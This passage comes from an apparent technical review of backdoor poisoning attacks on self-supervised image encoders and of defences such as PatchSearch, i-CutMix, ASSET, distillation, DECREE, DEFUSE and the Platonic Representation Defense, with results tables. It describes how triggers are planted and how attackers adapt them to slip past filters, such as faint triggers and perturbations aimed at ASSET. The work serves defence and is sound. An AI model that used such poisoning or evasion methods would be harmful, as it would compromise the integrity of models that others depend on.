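The next table shows averages over ten target classes. Recall is the share of poisoned images that the filter removes, and precision is the share of removed images that are poisoned. The last column is calculated from the other figures, with 650 poisoned images at the lower rate and 1,300 at the higher.

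| Encoder used for the search | Poisoning rate | Poisoned images among the top 20 | Recall | Precision | Images removed | Clean images removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BYOL, ResNet-18 | 0.5% | 99.5% | 98.0% | 58.8% | 1,115 | About 480 |
| MoCo-v3, ViT-B | 0.5% | 96.5% | 98.8% | 48.3% | 1,567 | About 925 |
| MoCo-v3, ViT-B | 1% | 97.5% | 99.0% | 59.5% | 2,368 | About 1,080 |

About half of the removed images are harmless, but they make up less than 1% of the training set. On average, only 8 to 13 poisoned images remain. That should be too few to create a backdoor, since even 65 stamped images had almost no effect in Saha and colleagues' tests with MoCo v2.

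The results after retraining confirm this. The table gives attack success rates on ImageNet-100, again averaged over ten targets. It includes i-CutMix, a change to the training procedure that Tejankar and colleagues tested alongside PatchSearch.

| Final encoder | Poisoning rate | No defence | i-CutMix | PatchSearch | Both | Clean encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo-v3 | 0.5% | 34.5% | 4.9% | 0.8% | 0.4% | 0.5% |
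| MoCo-v3 | 1% | 51.2% | 8.8% | 1.5% | 0.8% | 0.5% |
| BYOL | 0.5% | 42.0% | 7.4% | 0.7% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| MoCo v2 | 0.5% | 14.2% | 2.5% | 0.8% | 0.6% | 0.7% |

PatchSearch lowered clean accuracy by at most 0.6 points. In a test with MoCo v2 at a poisoning rate of 1%, accuracy was 49.4% with PatchSearch and 44.6% after distilling the encoder on trusted images, which made up a quarter of the data.

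PatchSearch also worked against several variations of the attack. When the poisoned images showed dishes from Food101, it removed 99.7% of them, and false positives fell from 3,127 to 32. When each poisoned image carried five patches, false positives fell from 1,997 to 42. On CIFAR-10, the classifier was unnecessary because the highest-scoring 10% of clusters contained all the poisoned images.

A developer rarely knows whether a dataset is poisoned, so the effect of the search on clean data matters too. PatchSearch removed about 6,000 images (5%) from a clean ImageNet-100, several times as many as it removed from the poisoned sets, and accuracy fell from 70.5% to 69.2%. One likely reason is that the search always returns 20 suspect patches. Without a trigger, these are ordinary patches, and a classifier trained to recognise 20 different ones will probably find something similar in many pictures.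 The developer can avoid this loss by looking at the 20 images before removing anything, since a coloured square that appears on most of them would be obvious.

The developer also has to guess the size of the trigger. Tejankar and colleagues suggest running the search with several window sizes and choosing the one whose poison scores have the highest relative standard deviation (the standard deviation divided by the mean). The right size makes a few images score far above the rest, while most images get similar scores with the wrong size. In tests with two targets and two pre-training methods, this rule always picked the size that put the most poisoned images in the top 20.

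### A backdoor too weak to find

When PatchSearch used a MoCo v2 encoder, only 52.5% of the 20 highest-scoring images were poisoned. The share was no higher among the top five, at 52.0%. Yet Tejankar and colleagues counted an average of 703 false positives from backdoored MoCo v2 encoders, about 20 times as many as from clean ones, so a backdoor can do measurable harm and still be hard to find.

A trigger can be strong enough to help the attacker but too weak for the search to find. The attacker gains from every triggered image that the classifier gets wrong, including borderline ones that need only a small change, whereas the search counts only images that move from the middle of one small cluster into another. The trigger also has to score higher than ordinary patches, and a weak trigger can easily rank below them. In a clean BYOL encoder, the strongest patch from the chimes class scored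 690, and the strongest from the papillon (a dog breed) class scored 170.

The averages may also combine very different results for different targets. With MoCo v2, the attack was far stronger for the tabby cat than for the ambulance, so the search may have found nearly all the poisoned images for some targets and almost none for others.

Tejankar and colleagues avoided this problem by searching with a MoCo-v3 encoder, which acquires the backdoor more easily, and then training MoCo v2 on the filtered images. False positives fell from 703 to 37, compared with 35 for a clean encoder. A developer should therefore search with an encoder that is easy to attack, even if the final one is not. This requires training an encoder just for the search, and the developer cannot be sure in advance which method a particular trigger affects most.

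### Poisoned images that PatchSearch misses

Tejankar and colleagues acknowledge that PatchSearch works only against patch triggers that are smaller than the objects in the pictures. A pattern like CTRL's covers the whole image, so no single square contains it.

CorruptEncoder does use a small patch, but its images are still hard to find. Zhang and colleagues ran PatchSearch on three kinds of poisoned image:

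| Attack | Success rate without a defence | Poisoned images that PatchSearch removed |
|---|---|---|
| Patch attack | 14.3% | 83.7% |
| CorruptEncoder with a patch | 89.9% | 37.1% |
| CorruptEncoder with a large, faint trigger | 71.7% | 2.7% |

CorruptEncoder's patch result shows that a strong backdoor is not always easy to find. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the unrelated backgrounds, which add varied features around the trigger. It may also be because these images contain both the trigger and a cut-out dog, which the encoder has learned to represent similarly, so Grad-CAM might highlight the dog instead of the patch. After filtering, about 410 of the 650 poisoned images remained, a poisoning rate of 0.3%. Zhang and colleagues did not report the success rate at this point, but they found that CorruptEncoder's success rises quickly at low poisoning rates and then levels off, so 410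 images may well be enough for the attack to work.

An attacker who expects PatchSearch can switch to the faint trigger in the last row. This trigger fills the part of the picture beside the object, so a 60-pixel window captures only a piece of it. The attack is somewhat weaker, but PatchSearch removed only 17 of the 650 poisoned images.

### Changing the training instead

A developer can also leave the poisoned images in place and make the encoder less likely to learn from them. The i-CutMix method cuts a random piece out of one training image and pastes it on another. The encoder then has to match the composite with both originals, in proportion to how much of each it contains. If a share $\lambda$ of the composite comes from image $A$ and the rest from image $B$, the loss is

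$$L = \lambda L_A + (1-\lambda) L_B$$

where $L_A$ is the usual loss with the other view of $A$ as the partner, and $L_B$ is the same for $B$. If a piece of a goose covers 30% of an ambulance, the ambulance counts for 0.7 of the loss and the goose for 0.3.

This needs no extra training run, and it raised the clean accuracy of poisoned MoCo-v3 encoders from 70.6% to 75.6%. To find out why it weakens the backdoor, Tejankar and colleagues changed its parts one at a time, using MoCo-v3 and the Rottweiler:

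| Training | Clean accuracy | False positives on patched images |
|---|---|---|
| Without i-CutMix | 70.5% | 1,412 |
| Full i-CutMix | 75.6% | 268 |
| Pasted pieces of other images, ordinary loss | 71.4% | 104 |
| Black boxes instead of pieces of other images | 71.5% | 1,333 |
| Random noise instead of pieces of other images | 70.5% | 1,480 |

The weighted loss produces most of the gain in accuracy, and the pasted pieces provide the protection. Covering part of the picture with black boxes or noise instead hardly affects the backdoor. Tejankar and colleagues think that pasted pieces force the encoder to use the whole image instead of small areas. A piece of a goose, unlike a black box, contains detail that the encoder would normally use to identify what a picture shows, so training with such pieces teaches it not to rely on one small area.

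Their measurements of ordinary patches support this. Training with i-CutMix reduced the strongest chime patch's score from 690 to 46, and the total score of the strongest patches from all classes fell by 71% for BYOL and 45% for MoCo-v3.

The protection is uneven, though. With BYOL and i-CutMix, the patch still made the classifier assign 932 images to "gas mask" (18.8%) and 602 to "American lobster" (12.2%). For "laptop", the number of false positives stayed at 356, but accuracy on patched images rose from 16.1% to 60.5%, so even there i-CutMix removed most of the damage. i-CutMix also does not identify any poisoned images, so a developer cannot use it to trace where they came from. Combining it with PatchSearch gives the best results, because PatchSearch removes nearly all the poisoned images and i-CutMix weakens the effect of the rest.

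Localized cropping, which Zhang and colleagues proposed as a defence against CorruptEncoder, also changes the training, by keeping the two crops of an image close together. With the area for the second crop extended by 20%, it stopped CorruptEncoder and cut the success rate of the stronger CorruptEncoder+ from 97.8% to 0.8%.

Localized cropping lowered clean accuracy from 60.8% to 56.2% even without any poisoned images, probably because nearby crops are easier to match and the encoder learns less from them about how the parts of an object belong together. Other changes to the views were worse defences. ContrastiveCrop, which picks crops likely to contain the main object, left CorruptEncoder's success rate at 90.8%, since its crops also tended to include the trigger. Keeping random cropping but dropping all other changes, such as blur and recolouring, lowered accuracy by about 17 points and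 still left a success rate of 69.3%.

Localized cropping may also fail against other attacks. It could even strengthen the simpler patch attack, which seems to depend on pairs of views that both show the patch.

### Filters that do not look for a patch

*ASSET* (Pan, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) describes a filter that makes no assumption about the trigger's shape or size. It requires a base set, a small collection of images known to be clean. These images need no labels, and the main tests used 1,000 of them.

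ASSET trains a separate network, the detector, with two opposing goals. For each image $x$, the detector outputs $k$ numbers $f_1(x)$ to $f_k(x)$, and the loss is their variance:

$$L(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\left(f_i(x) - \bar f(x)\right)^2$$

Here $\bar f(x)$ is the average of the $k$ numbers. For example, outputs of 2, 2 and 2 have a loss of 0, while 6, 0 and 0 have a loss of 8. Training alternates between lowering the loss on the base set and raising it on the suspect set. Clean images in the suspect set resemble the base set, so the two steps roughly cancel out for them. Nothing in the base set resembles the poisoned images, so their loss keeps rising.

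This simple version fails when poisoned images are rare or when the encoder learns the backdoor slowly. A small batch then contains few poisoned images or none, and raising the loss mostly affects clean ones. In a test on labelled data with 5% of the images poisoned, it flagged 39.0% of the poisoned images and 37.3% of the clean ones.

Pan and colleagues therefore added an inner step. A tiny network receives representations from an encoder trained on the suspect data and learns to separate a batch of suspect images from a batch of base images. It cannot confidently separate clean images, because they look the same in both batches. The images it most confidently assigns to the suspect batch are probably poisoned, and only these go on to the step that raises the loss. With this addition, ASSET caught 99.5% of the poisoned images in the same test and flagged 5.2% of the clean ones.

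The filter also needs a loss threshold to separate clean images from poisoned ones. Pan and colleagues assume the attacker has poisoned at most half of the dataset. They set aside the half with the highest loss, fit a bell curve to the losses of the other half, and flag every image whose loss would be extremely unlikely under that curve. The developer therefore doesn't have to guess the poisoning rate.

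The following table shows the results for CTRL at a poisoning rate of 1%.

| Dataset | Method | Poisoned images caught | Clean images flagged | Success rate before | Success rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SimCLR | 97.4% | 0.69% | 81.4% | 2.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | MoCo-v3 | 98.2% | 0.32% | 56.3% | 3.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | BYOL | 94.6% | 0.57% | 39.7% | 4.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | MAE | 97.2% | 0.73% | 15.9% | 3.4% |
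| ImageNet-100 | SimCLR | 92.9% | 0.34% | 25.0% | 1.4% |
| ImageNet-100 | MoCo-v3 | 91.4% | 0.10% | 23.6% | 2.1% |
| ImageNet-100 | BYOL | 97.4% | 0.21% | 40.9% | 1.4% |
| ImageNet-100 | MAE | 98.8% | 0.17% | 30.7% | 1.7% |

Pan and colleagues give the first success rate as 81.4% in one place and 61.4% in another. Either way, ASSET reduced it to nearly the level of a clean encoder. Beatrix, the best of the older detectors they adapted to unlabelled data, caught 73.4% of CTRL's images in the same test and left a success rate of 16.8%.

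Against coloured patches on ImageNet-100, ASSET caught 88.6% to 94.2% of the poisoned images. PatchSearch caught at least 98% without a base set, though the tests used different networks. On CIFAR-10, the density search with OPTICS caught 99.6% of CTRL's images, also without a base set. ASSET's advantage is that one procedure worked against both kinds of trigger. Pan and colleagues published ASSET before BLTO and Noisy Alignment appeared, so they did not test it against those attacks. Gupta and Passerone proposed a newer filter for web data in 2026, but no one has tested it with a backdoor trigger.

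Pan and colleagues argue that a perfect detector of poisoned images must exist. The lowest possible error of any detector that separates two kinds of image is $\frac{1}{2}(1 - d)$, where $d$ is the total variation distance between their distributions. This distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. They reason that images with a trigger do not occur naturally, so $d$ is 1 and the lowest possible error is 0. However, the formula does not provide a way to find that detector, or to determine whether 1,000 clean images are enough to learn it.

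The quality of the base set matters more than its size. In tests on labelled CIFAR-10 images with a visible trigger, ASSET caught 98.2% of the poisoned images with a base set of only ten images. But when 10 of 1,000 base images were poisoned, it caught only 0.16%. A random sample of 1,000 images from a set with a poisoning rate of 1% would contain about ten poisoned images, and a person checking the sample would probably miss a trigger as faint as CTRL's. Taking the base set from another dataset is also risky. ASSET caught 87.3% of the poisoned images when the base set came from STL-10, which is similar to CIFAR-10, but with traffic signs it flagged every clean image and missed every poisoned one.

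Attackers who know the detector can also adapt to it. Again using labelled data, Pan and colleagues made small changes to each poisoned image to lower its loss in the detector, ASSET. When the attacker knew ASSET's network and base set, its detection rate for one visible trigger fell from 99.5% to 60.6%, and the attack succeeded 58.3% of the time after filtering. When the developer used a different type of network, ASSET caught 99.7% of the poisoned images. Someone who posts photographs online would seldom know either the network or the base set.

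These tests also weaken the case for using MAE instead of a filter. MAE resisted the patch attack in earlier experiments, but on ImageNet-100 CTRL succeeded more often with MAE (30.7%) than with SimCLR or MoCo-v3. MAE can also be less accurate when labels are scarce. When Tejankar and colleagues fine-tuned on 1% of the ImageNet-100 labels, a poisoned MAE reached 65.7% accuracy, compared with 78.2% for a MoCo-v3 encoder protected by PatchSearch and i-CutMix. With 10% of the labels, the gap was less than one percentage point.

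### Filtering a billion images

PatchSearch and ASSET both need an encoder already trained on the suspect data. On ImageNet-100, Tejankar and colleagues needed about 16 hours to train a MoCo-v3 encoder and 1.5 hours to run PatchSearch. They trained on eight A100 graphics cards and searched on four slower RTX 3090s. If the 16 hours refer to the eight A100s, training took about 128 card-hours and the search took six.

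A billion images is about 7,900 times the size of ImageNet-100. With the same small network and the same 200 passes, training the first encoder would take about a million A100-hours, or six weeks on 1,000 A100s. Training on web-scale collections uses each image far fewer times, and two passes would take only about 10,000 A100-hours. The search would then need more compute than training the first encoder, about 48,000 hours on RTX 3090s if it grew in proportion to the collection. The developer would also have to train the final encoder, but that is necessary even without a filter.

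A developer can save compute by stopping the first encoder's training early, because the attack on BYOL was already strong well before the end. How early depends on the target. After 60 of the 200 passes, the Rottweiler's backdoor was already stronger than at the end, but the ambulance's patch caused only 285 false positives, compared with 1,042 after 100 passes and 896 at the end. Stopping halfway would therefore have been safe for both.

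Training for only two passes is riskier because the resulting backdoor might be as faint as the one in MoCo v2, strong enough to do some harm but too weak for the search to find. Using a small sample would not help either, because a random million images from a billion would contain, on average, fewer than one of 650 stamped photographs.

The search also depends on how common the poisoned images are. If PatchSearch still used 1,000 clusters, each would hold about a million images. Even if all 650 stamped images were in one cluster and that cluster survived to the last round, the search would sample only about 50 of its images, with about a 3% chance of finding a stamped one. Keeping the clusters as small as on ImageNet-100 would require nearly eight million clusters, so the estimate above assumes that the search grows with the collection.

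A larger collection would also produce more false alarms. PatchSearch with MoCo-v3 removed about 0.7% of the clean images in ImageNet-100. At that rate, it would remove 7 million clean images from a collection of a billion to catch about 640 poisoned ones. ASSET would remove between 1 million and 3.5 million clean images at its ImageNet-100 rates. Losing such a small share of the images would hardly affect the encoder, but nobody could check all the removed images by hand to find out whether an attack had taken place.

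Rare poison makes it easier to get the clean base set that ASSET needs. If 650 images in a billion were poisoned, a random sample of 1,000 would almost certainly be clean, so the developer could use it without checking it. But most batches would also contain no poisoned images, which would make the inner step's task much harder. The lowest poisoning rate at which Pan and colleagues tested ASSET on unlabelled data was 0.5%, more than 7,000 times the rate in this example.

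## Repairing a poisoned encoder or screening its inputs

Many people who use an encoder never see its training data, which may be private or no longer online. They cannot remove poisoned images and pre-train again, but they can still try to train the backdoor out of the encoder, search it for a trigger, or check each incoming image before they trust the classifier's answer.

### Copying the encoder on clean images

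Alongside their attack, Saha and colleagues proposed repairing the poisoned encoder by distillation. The user trains a second network, the student, to imitate the poisoned encoder, the teacher, on images known to be clean. The images need no labels. Because none of them carries the trigger, the student never trains on the teacher's response to it.

With a classifier, the student could simply copy the teacher's class probabilities. An encoder has no classes, so Saha and colleagues used CompRess, a method that copies similarities instead. It compares each clean image with a random set of other images, called anchors, and turns the similarities into probabilities. If $f_T$ is the teacher, $f_S$ the student, $a_i$ an anchor and $\tau$ a temperature as in InfoNCE, the probabilities for the teacher and the student are

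$$p_i(x) = \frac{e^{f_T(x)\cdot f_T(a_i)/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{f_T(x)\cdot f_T(a_j)/\tau}} \qquad q_i(x) = \frac{e^{f_S(x)\cdot f_T(a_i)/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{f_S(x)\cdot f_T(a_j)/\tau}}$$

Both formulas use the teacher's representations of the anchors, so the student has to place its own output among them. The loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are the same:

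$$L(x) = \sum_i p_i(x) \log\frac{p_i(x)}{q_i(x)}$$

Suppose the anchors are a Rottweiler, a cat and a van. If the teacher's probabilities for a photograph are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the student's are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the loss is 0.09. Training then moves the student's representation of the photograph closer to the Rottweiler.

Saha and colleagues tested the repair on MoCo v2 encoders pre-trained on ImageNet-100 with 1% of the images poisoned. The table gives averages. The numbers of images and the success rates are calculated from the shares and the false positives.

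| Encoder | Clean images for distillation | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on patched images | False positives on patched images | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | None | 50.1% | 31.8% | 1,683 | 34.0% |
| Distilled on 25% of the dataset | About 32,000 | 44.6% | 42.0% | 38 | 0.8% |
| Distilled on 10% | About 13,000 | 38.3% | 35.7% | 45 | 0.9% |
| Distilled on 5% | About 6,400 | 32.1% | 29.4% | 54 | 1.1% |

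Distillation almost completely removes the backdoor, even with the smallest set of clean images. Most of the remaining false positives are ordinary mistakes, since the distilled encoders also produced 35 to 41 false positives on images without the patch.

The repair stops the attacker from choosing which wrong answer the encoder gives, but it lowers accuracy, and the loss grows quickly as the clean data shrinks. With clean data equal to 5% of the dataset, the repaired encoder classifies 29.4% of patched images correctly, compared with 31.8% for the poisoned one.

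Tejankar and colleagues object that many users do not have this much trusted data, and that the data may introduce its own biases into the repaired encoder. Such biases could be serious for an encoder trained on a billion web images. ImageNet would provide plenty of clean pictures for distillation, but the student would learn to copy the teacher only on the kinds of picture in ImageNet.

*The Platonic Defense* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) mentions two newer repair methods but does not include either in its comparison. MIMIC guides the distillation to suppress backdoor features selectively, and Mudjacking patches the compromised encoder.

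### Fine-tuning

Users who have labelled images for their own task often fine-tune the whole encoder anyway, which weakens the backdoor but does not remove it. Tejankar and colleagues measured a drop from 1,709 to 686 false positives with MoCo-v3, which still left an attack success rate of 13.9%.

A likely reason so much of the backdoor survives is that the labelled images do not contain the trigger. The fine-tuning loss therefore does not penalise the encoder for reacting to it, and the reaction weakens only as a side effect of other changes to the weights. Distillation also uses clean images, but the student does not inherit the teacher's weights, so it would have to learn the reaction from scratch.

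More labels may weaken the backdoor when the encoder is fine-tuned, as they did when Tejankar and colleagues fine-tuned a masked autoencoder. But if the encoder is frozen, extra labels make the attack stronger. A user with a large labelled dataset therefore has a security reason to fine-tune the whole encoder, although this may not remove the backdoor completely.

### Searching an encoder for a trigger

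Neural Cleanse looks for a small pattern that pushes images into one class, so it needs a classifier. DECREE, which Feng, Tao and colleagues published in 2023, adapts the idea to encoders. It relies on the fact that a strong backdoor gives all triggered images nearly the same representation, whatever they show. The software pastes a candidate pattern on many unrelated images and adjusts it to minimise, in outline,

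$$-\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\neq j} f(x_i')\cdot f(x_j') + \lambda\,|m|$$

Here $x_i'$ is the $i$-th of $n$ images with the pattern pasted on it, $|m|$ is the area that the pattern covers, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily the search penalizes large patterns. It should take a large pattern to make a clean encoder give unrelated images similar embeddings. If a small one is enough, the encoder being tested probably has a backdoor.

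SSL-Cleanse (Zheng, Xue and colleagues, 2024) sorts the representations into clusters, treats the clusters as classes, and then applies the kind of backdoor search designed for supervised classifiers. It also tries to remove any backdoor it finds. Chen and colleagues argue that defences built on such substitute labels work only if the images fall into a fixed, limited set of classes, which is a questionable assumption for a general-purpose encoder.

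*DEFUSE* reports a test of DECREE against seven attacks, in which detection rates varied widely. DECREE caught 76.7% of triggered images when the attacker had poisoned image-caption pairs, 70.4% for BLTO and 56.9% for CTRL. It caught only 0.1% for the ordinary patch attack, even though the trigger is a small square, which this kind of search should find.

The patch attack succeeded only 51.2% of the time, so a weak backdoor might explain that result. But DECREE also caught just 0.1% for DRUPE, an attack by someone who controls the training, even though DRUPE succeeded 99.8% of the time. The test is also somewhat unfair to DECREE, which was designed to judge whole encoders, not individual images. Neither *DEFUSE* nor *The Platonic Defense* tested SSL-Cleanse, so there is no comparison of it with DECREE on the same encoders.

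### Rebuilding the image from its representation

A user can check each incoming image instead of the encoder. If a photograph of a cat carries the trigger, the poisoned encoder gives it a representation similar to that of a Rottweiler photograph. A picture rebuilt from that representation should then show a dog, and the mismatch with the input would reveal the attack.

DeDe, which Hou, Li and Yao published in 2025, uses a decoder for this. The decoder receives the suspicious representation $z$ and a few visible pieces of the image, $x_{\text{vis}}$, and fills in the rest. The error on the hidden part $M$ is

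$$L_{\text{rec}} = \frac{1}{|M|}\left\lVert M \odot \left(x - g(x_{\text{vis}}, z)\right)\right\rVert^2$$

where $g$ is the decoder and $\odot$ restricts the comparison to the hidden pixels. A large error suggests that the representation does not belong to the image.

The visible pieces are a weakness because the decoder can use them to rebuild the image while largely ignoring the representation. In a test on small pictures of traffic signs, a 4 × 4 pixel trigger succeeded 96% of the time, but the rebuilt images closely resembled the originals and detection became noticeably less accurate.

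*DEFUSE*, from August 2026, gives the generator only the representation. It adapts Stable Diffusion XL, a public image generator that normally takes a text prompt. Stable Diffusion XL is a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise from pictures. It creates a picture by starting from pure noise and removing a little at a time.

The method converts the representation $f(x)$ into four vectors, written $f(x)W$, which replace the prompt. It then fine-tunes the layers that process the prompt, using the loss

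$$L = \mathbb{E}\left\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta\big(x_t, t, f(x)W\big)\right\rVert^2$$

In this formula, $\epsilon$ is the noise added to a training image, $x_t$ is the noisy image at step $t$, and $\epsilon_\theta$ is the network's estimate of the noise. The generator's earlier training on ordinary pictures helps it produce a realistic image from very little information.

When a new image $x$ arrives, the generator produces a picture $\hat x$ from $f(x)$. A second, trusted encoder $\phi$ then measures how similar the two pictures are:

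$$s(x) = \frac{\phi(x)\cdot\phi(\hat x)}{\lVert\phi(x)\rVert\,\lVert\phi(\hat x)\rVert}$$

The default $\phi$ is DINOv2, and the software flags an image if $s(x)$ is below 0.1. Comparing pixels would work poorly because a reconstructed cat may appear elsewhere in the image or face the other way.

Across three attacks, comparing images by meaning detected triggered images better than comparing them by pixels. The AUROC is the probability that a random triggered image is rated more suspicious than a random clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. DINOv2 similarity had an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.997, while pixel distance had 0.61 to 0.74.

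### Results and false alarms

The next table gives the main results from *DEFUSE*. AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, summarises how well a detector balances missed triggers against false alarms. Random guessing gives an AUPRC equal to the share of test images that carry a trigger. Several detectors scored close to 0.5, so that share was probably about half. The last column is calculated from recall and precision on that assumption.

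| Attack | How the attacker planted the backdoor | AUPRC, DeDe | AUPRC, *DEFUSE* | Triggered images caught by *DEFUSE* | Precision | Clean images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch attack | Poisoned photographs | 0.52 | 0.81 | 85.2% | 81.0% | About 20% |
| BLTO | Poisoned photographs | 0.52 | 0.88 | 86.8% | 81.4% | About 20% |
| CTRL | Poisoned data, CLIP encoder | 0.46 | 0.84 | 75.5% | 77.0% | About 23% |
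| CLIP Backdoor | Poisoned image-caption pairs | 0.59 | 0.96 | 98.0% | 92.3% | About 8% |
| BadEncoder | Control of training | 0.67 | 0.89 | 93.4% | 84.3% | About 17% |
| DRUPE | Control of training | 0.73 | 0.81 | 80.2% | 84.7% | About 14% |
| BadCLIP | Control of training, CLIP encoder | 0.52 | 0.90 | 92.2% | 83.2% | About 19% |

Only the first two rows concern encoders pre-trained on poisoned photographs without captions. In both, *DEFUSE* detects about six in seven triggered images. It does somewhat better on BadEncoder but not on DRUPE, which was designed to make triggered representations hard to distinguish from clean ones.

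DeDe performs close to chance on all four poisoning attacks. It flagged 96.2% of CTRL's triggered images but also nearly all the clean ones, so its precision was only 50.6%. *DEFUSE* attributes the poor performance to image size, because the test used images of 224 × 224 pixels and DeDe's designers used 64 × 64.

False alarms are the main obstacle to using *DEFUSE*. Suppose a classifier receives 10,000 images, ten of which carry the patch. At the rates in the first row, the screen would catch eight or nine of them but also flag about 2,000 clean images, so fewer than one in 200 flagged images would carry the patch. Users would have to check a fifth of all the images by some other means before acting on the results.

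The false-alarm rates that *DEFUSE* reports directly come from specialised images, on which the generator had not been fine-tuned:

| Images | Triggered images caught | Clean images flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 87% | 17% |
| Skin lesions | 97% | 8% |
| Aerial photographs, AID dataset | 80% | 2% |
| Aerial photographs, NWPU-RESISC45 dataset | 89% | 10% |

These rates vary widely and would be hard to predict for a new task without triggered images to test on. The best threshold also varies by dataset. *DEFUSE* estimates it from the typical DINOv2 similarity of the rebuilt images, but this similarity explains only about two thirds of the variation. Crowded scenes and images without a clear main object get low similarity scores even when clean, so they probably cause many of the false alarms.

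The same problem appeared in a test with rarer triggers, where the researchers used *DEFUSE* to filter a training set with 1% of its images poisoned, removing at most 10% of the data. It found 43.8% of the poisoned images from the patch attack, and the attack still succeeded 49.1% of the time after retraining, compared with 51.2% before. Adding a classifier like the one in PatchSearch, trained with the help of 10,000 clean images, raised the share of poisoned images found to 99.8% and nearly eliminated the backdoor. But this remedy requires access to the training data, which the user of a finished encoder does not have.

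*DEFUSE* can also replace a suspicious image instead of rejecting it. The generator adds some noise to the image and then rebuilds it, guided by the representation. In tests on two CLIP encoders, this reduced the attack success rate from 95.2% to 8.0% and from 88.9% to zero. However, the classifier labelled only 22.0% and 28.4% of the rebuilt images correctly, though it seldom assigned the others to the target class.

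### Attackers who know about the screen

*DEFUSE* was also tested against an attacker who knows the encoder, the generator and DINOv2. This attacker changes each pixel value in a triggered image by at most 16 on a scale of 0 to 255, to make the rebuilt picture resemble the original. On 50 images, this lowered the AUROC to 0.78. Adding random noise to the images before screening raised it to 0.90.

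That is a fairly good result against a well-informed attacker, but the test was small and the attacker did not try to get past the added noise. Research on adversarial examples has often found that defences based on random noise fail once the attacker plans for them, so the 0.90 may be optimistic.

In another test, the attacker contaminated the images used to adapt the generator. Detection hardly changed even when 30,000 of them, about 3.3% of the total, contained the trigger, probably because the generator already modelled natural images well. *DEFUSE* therefore does not need a perfectly clean dataset for this step, unlike distillation, which depends entirely on clean images to repair the encoder.

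### Comparing the encoder with other encoders

The Platonic Representation Defense, which Chen and colleagues published in June 2026, compares representations directly, without first rebuilding the image. It is named after the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the idea that large models trained separately come to represent the world in similar ways. If one encoder places a picture of a cat near Rottweilers and several others place it near cats, something is probably wrong with the first encoder.

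The representations of different encoders have different lengths and no common coordinates, so the software cannot compare them as they are. Chen and colleagues train a transformer that converts the suspect encoder's representation into a vector $h^s$ and the representations of $K$ reference encoders into vectors $h^{r_1}$ to $h^{r_K}$. They define an energy $E$, which is low when the vectors agree:

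$$-E = \alpha \cdot \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \cos\left(h^s, h^{r_k}\right) + \beta$$

Training adjusts the transformer and the numbers $\alpha$ and $\beta$, using only clean images. All representations in a matched example come from the same image, while a mismatched example has at least one from a different image. The loss trains the network to distinguish the two kinds, using $1/(1+e^{E})$ as the probability that an example is matched.

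For instance, with $\alpha = 5$ and $\beta = -1.4$, an average cosine of 0.9 gives a probability of 0.96, and an average cosine of 0.1 gives 0.29. The default reference models are DINOv2 and the image encoder of SigLIP2, a model trained on images and text.

A second version repairs the representation. It learns to recover a clean representation $z$ after the addition of noise, with the help of the references:

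$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\lambda(\sigma)\left\lVert D\big(z + \sigma\epsilon,\; z^{r_1}, \dots, z^{r_K},\; \sigma\big) - z\right\rVert^2\right]$$

Here $D$ is the network, $\epsilon$ is random noise, $\sigma$ is its strength, and $\lambda(\sigma)$ balances the different noise levels. Applying the network repeatedly to a suspicious representation pulls it towards one that fits the references. The downstream classifier then uses the repaired representation.

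### How much the comparison achieves

Chen and colleagues tested seven attacks on an image encoder, including the patch attack, CTRL, BLTO, CorruptEncoder and Noisy Alignment. On average, the repair reduced the attack success rate from 99.18% to 3.43% and raised accuracy on triggered images from 0.60% to 66.49%. Clean accuracy was 77.47%, slightly higher than without the defence. The repair was least effective against Noisy Alignment, which still had a success rate of 18.2%. Training the detector and the repair network together lowered that rate to 4.2%.

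These averages do not measure how well the method works on encoders pre-trained on poisoned photographs. Although most of the seven attacks were designed for poisoned data, Chen and colleagues planted all of them by fine-tuning a finished encoder on a small poisoned set. They also added a loss term that preserved the encoder's normal behaviour, which only someone who controls training could do. This explains why the average success rate before the repair was 99%, far above what the patch attack or CTRL usually achieves in pre-training.

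Weaker backdoors may be harder to detect. If the trigger moves a cat image's representation only part of the way towards those of the Rottweilers, it still agrees fairly well with the references. The *DEFUSE* results for the patch attack and BLTO are a better guide here, because the encoders in those tests acquired their backdoors from poisoned images during pre-training.

Like *DEFUSE*, the method was compared with DeDe. Chen and colleagues tried to use DeDe for repair by changing a representation until the decoder's error fell. On an encoder attacked with BadEncoder, one setting reduced the attack's success rate from 100% to 22.5%, but clean accuracy dropped from 88.4% to 47.4%. Under every setting, the classifier was right on at most 0.2% of triggered images. The decoder's error could push a representation away from the target class, but it did not show where the representation belonged,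 which is information the references supply.

For detection, the energy reached an AUROC above 0.99 on Noisy Alignment and on the attack with poisoned captions. Chen and colleagues do not report how many clean images a working threshold would flag. They offer a theoretical guarantee instead. Let $\gamma$ be the difference between the average energy of mismatched and matched examples, and let $\kappa$ measure how widely the energies spread around each average. With a threshold halfway between the averages, the share of errors on either side is at most

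$$e^{-\gamma^2/(8\kappa^2)}$$

If the energy always lies within a range of width $R$, the condition behind this bound holds with $\kappa = R/2$. But $\gamma$ cannot be larger than $R$, so the bound on the share of clean images that cause false alarms is then at least $e^{-1/2}$, or 61%, which is too high to be of practical value. A useful guarantee would need evidence that the energies cluster much more tightly, which the theorem does not include.

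The theorem also concerns representations of a different, random image, whereas the representation of a triggered image may retain some of the original content.

Comparing vectors takes much less compute than generating pictures, but the user has to run every reference encoder on every image. Someone who trusts DINOv2 enough to correct a suspect encoder could often build the classifier on DINOv2 instead. The defence makes more sense when the suspect encoder has abilities that the references lack, or when replacing it would mean rebuilding many existing classifiers.

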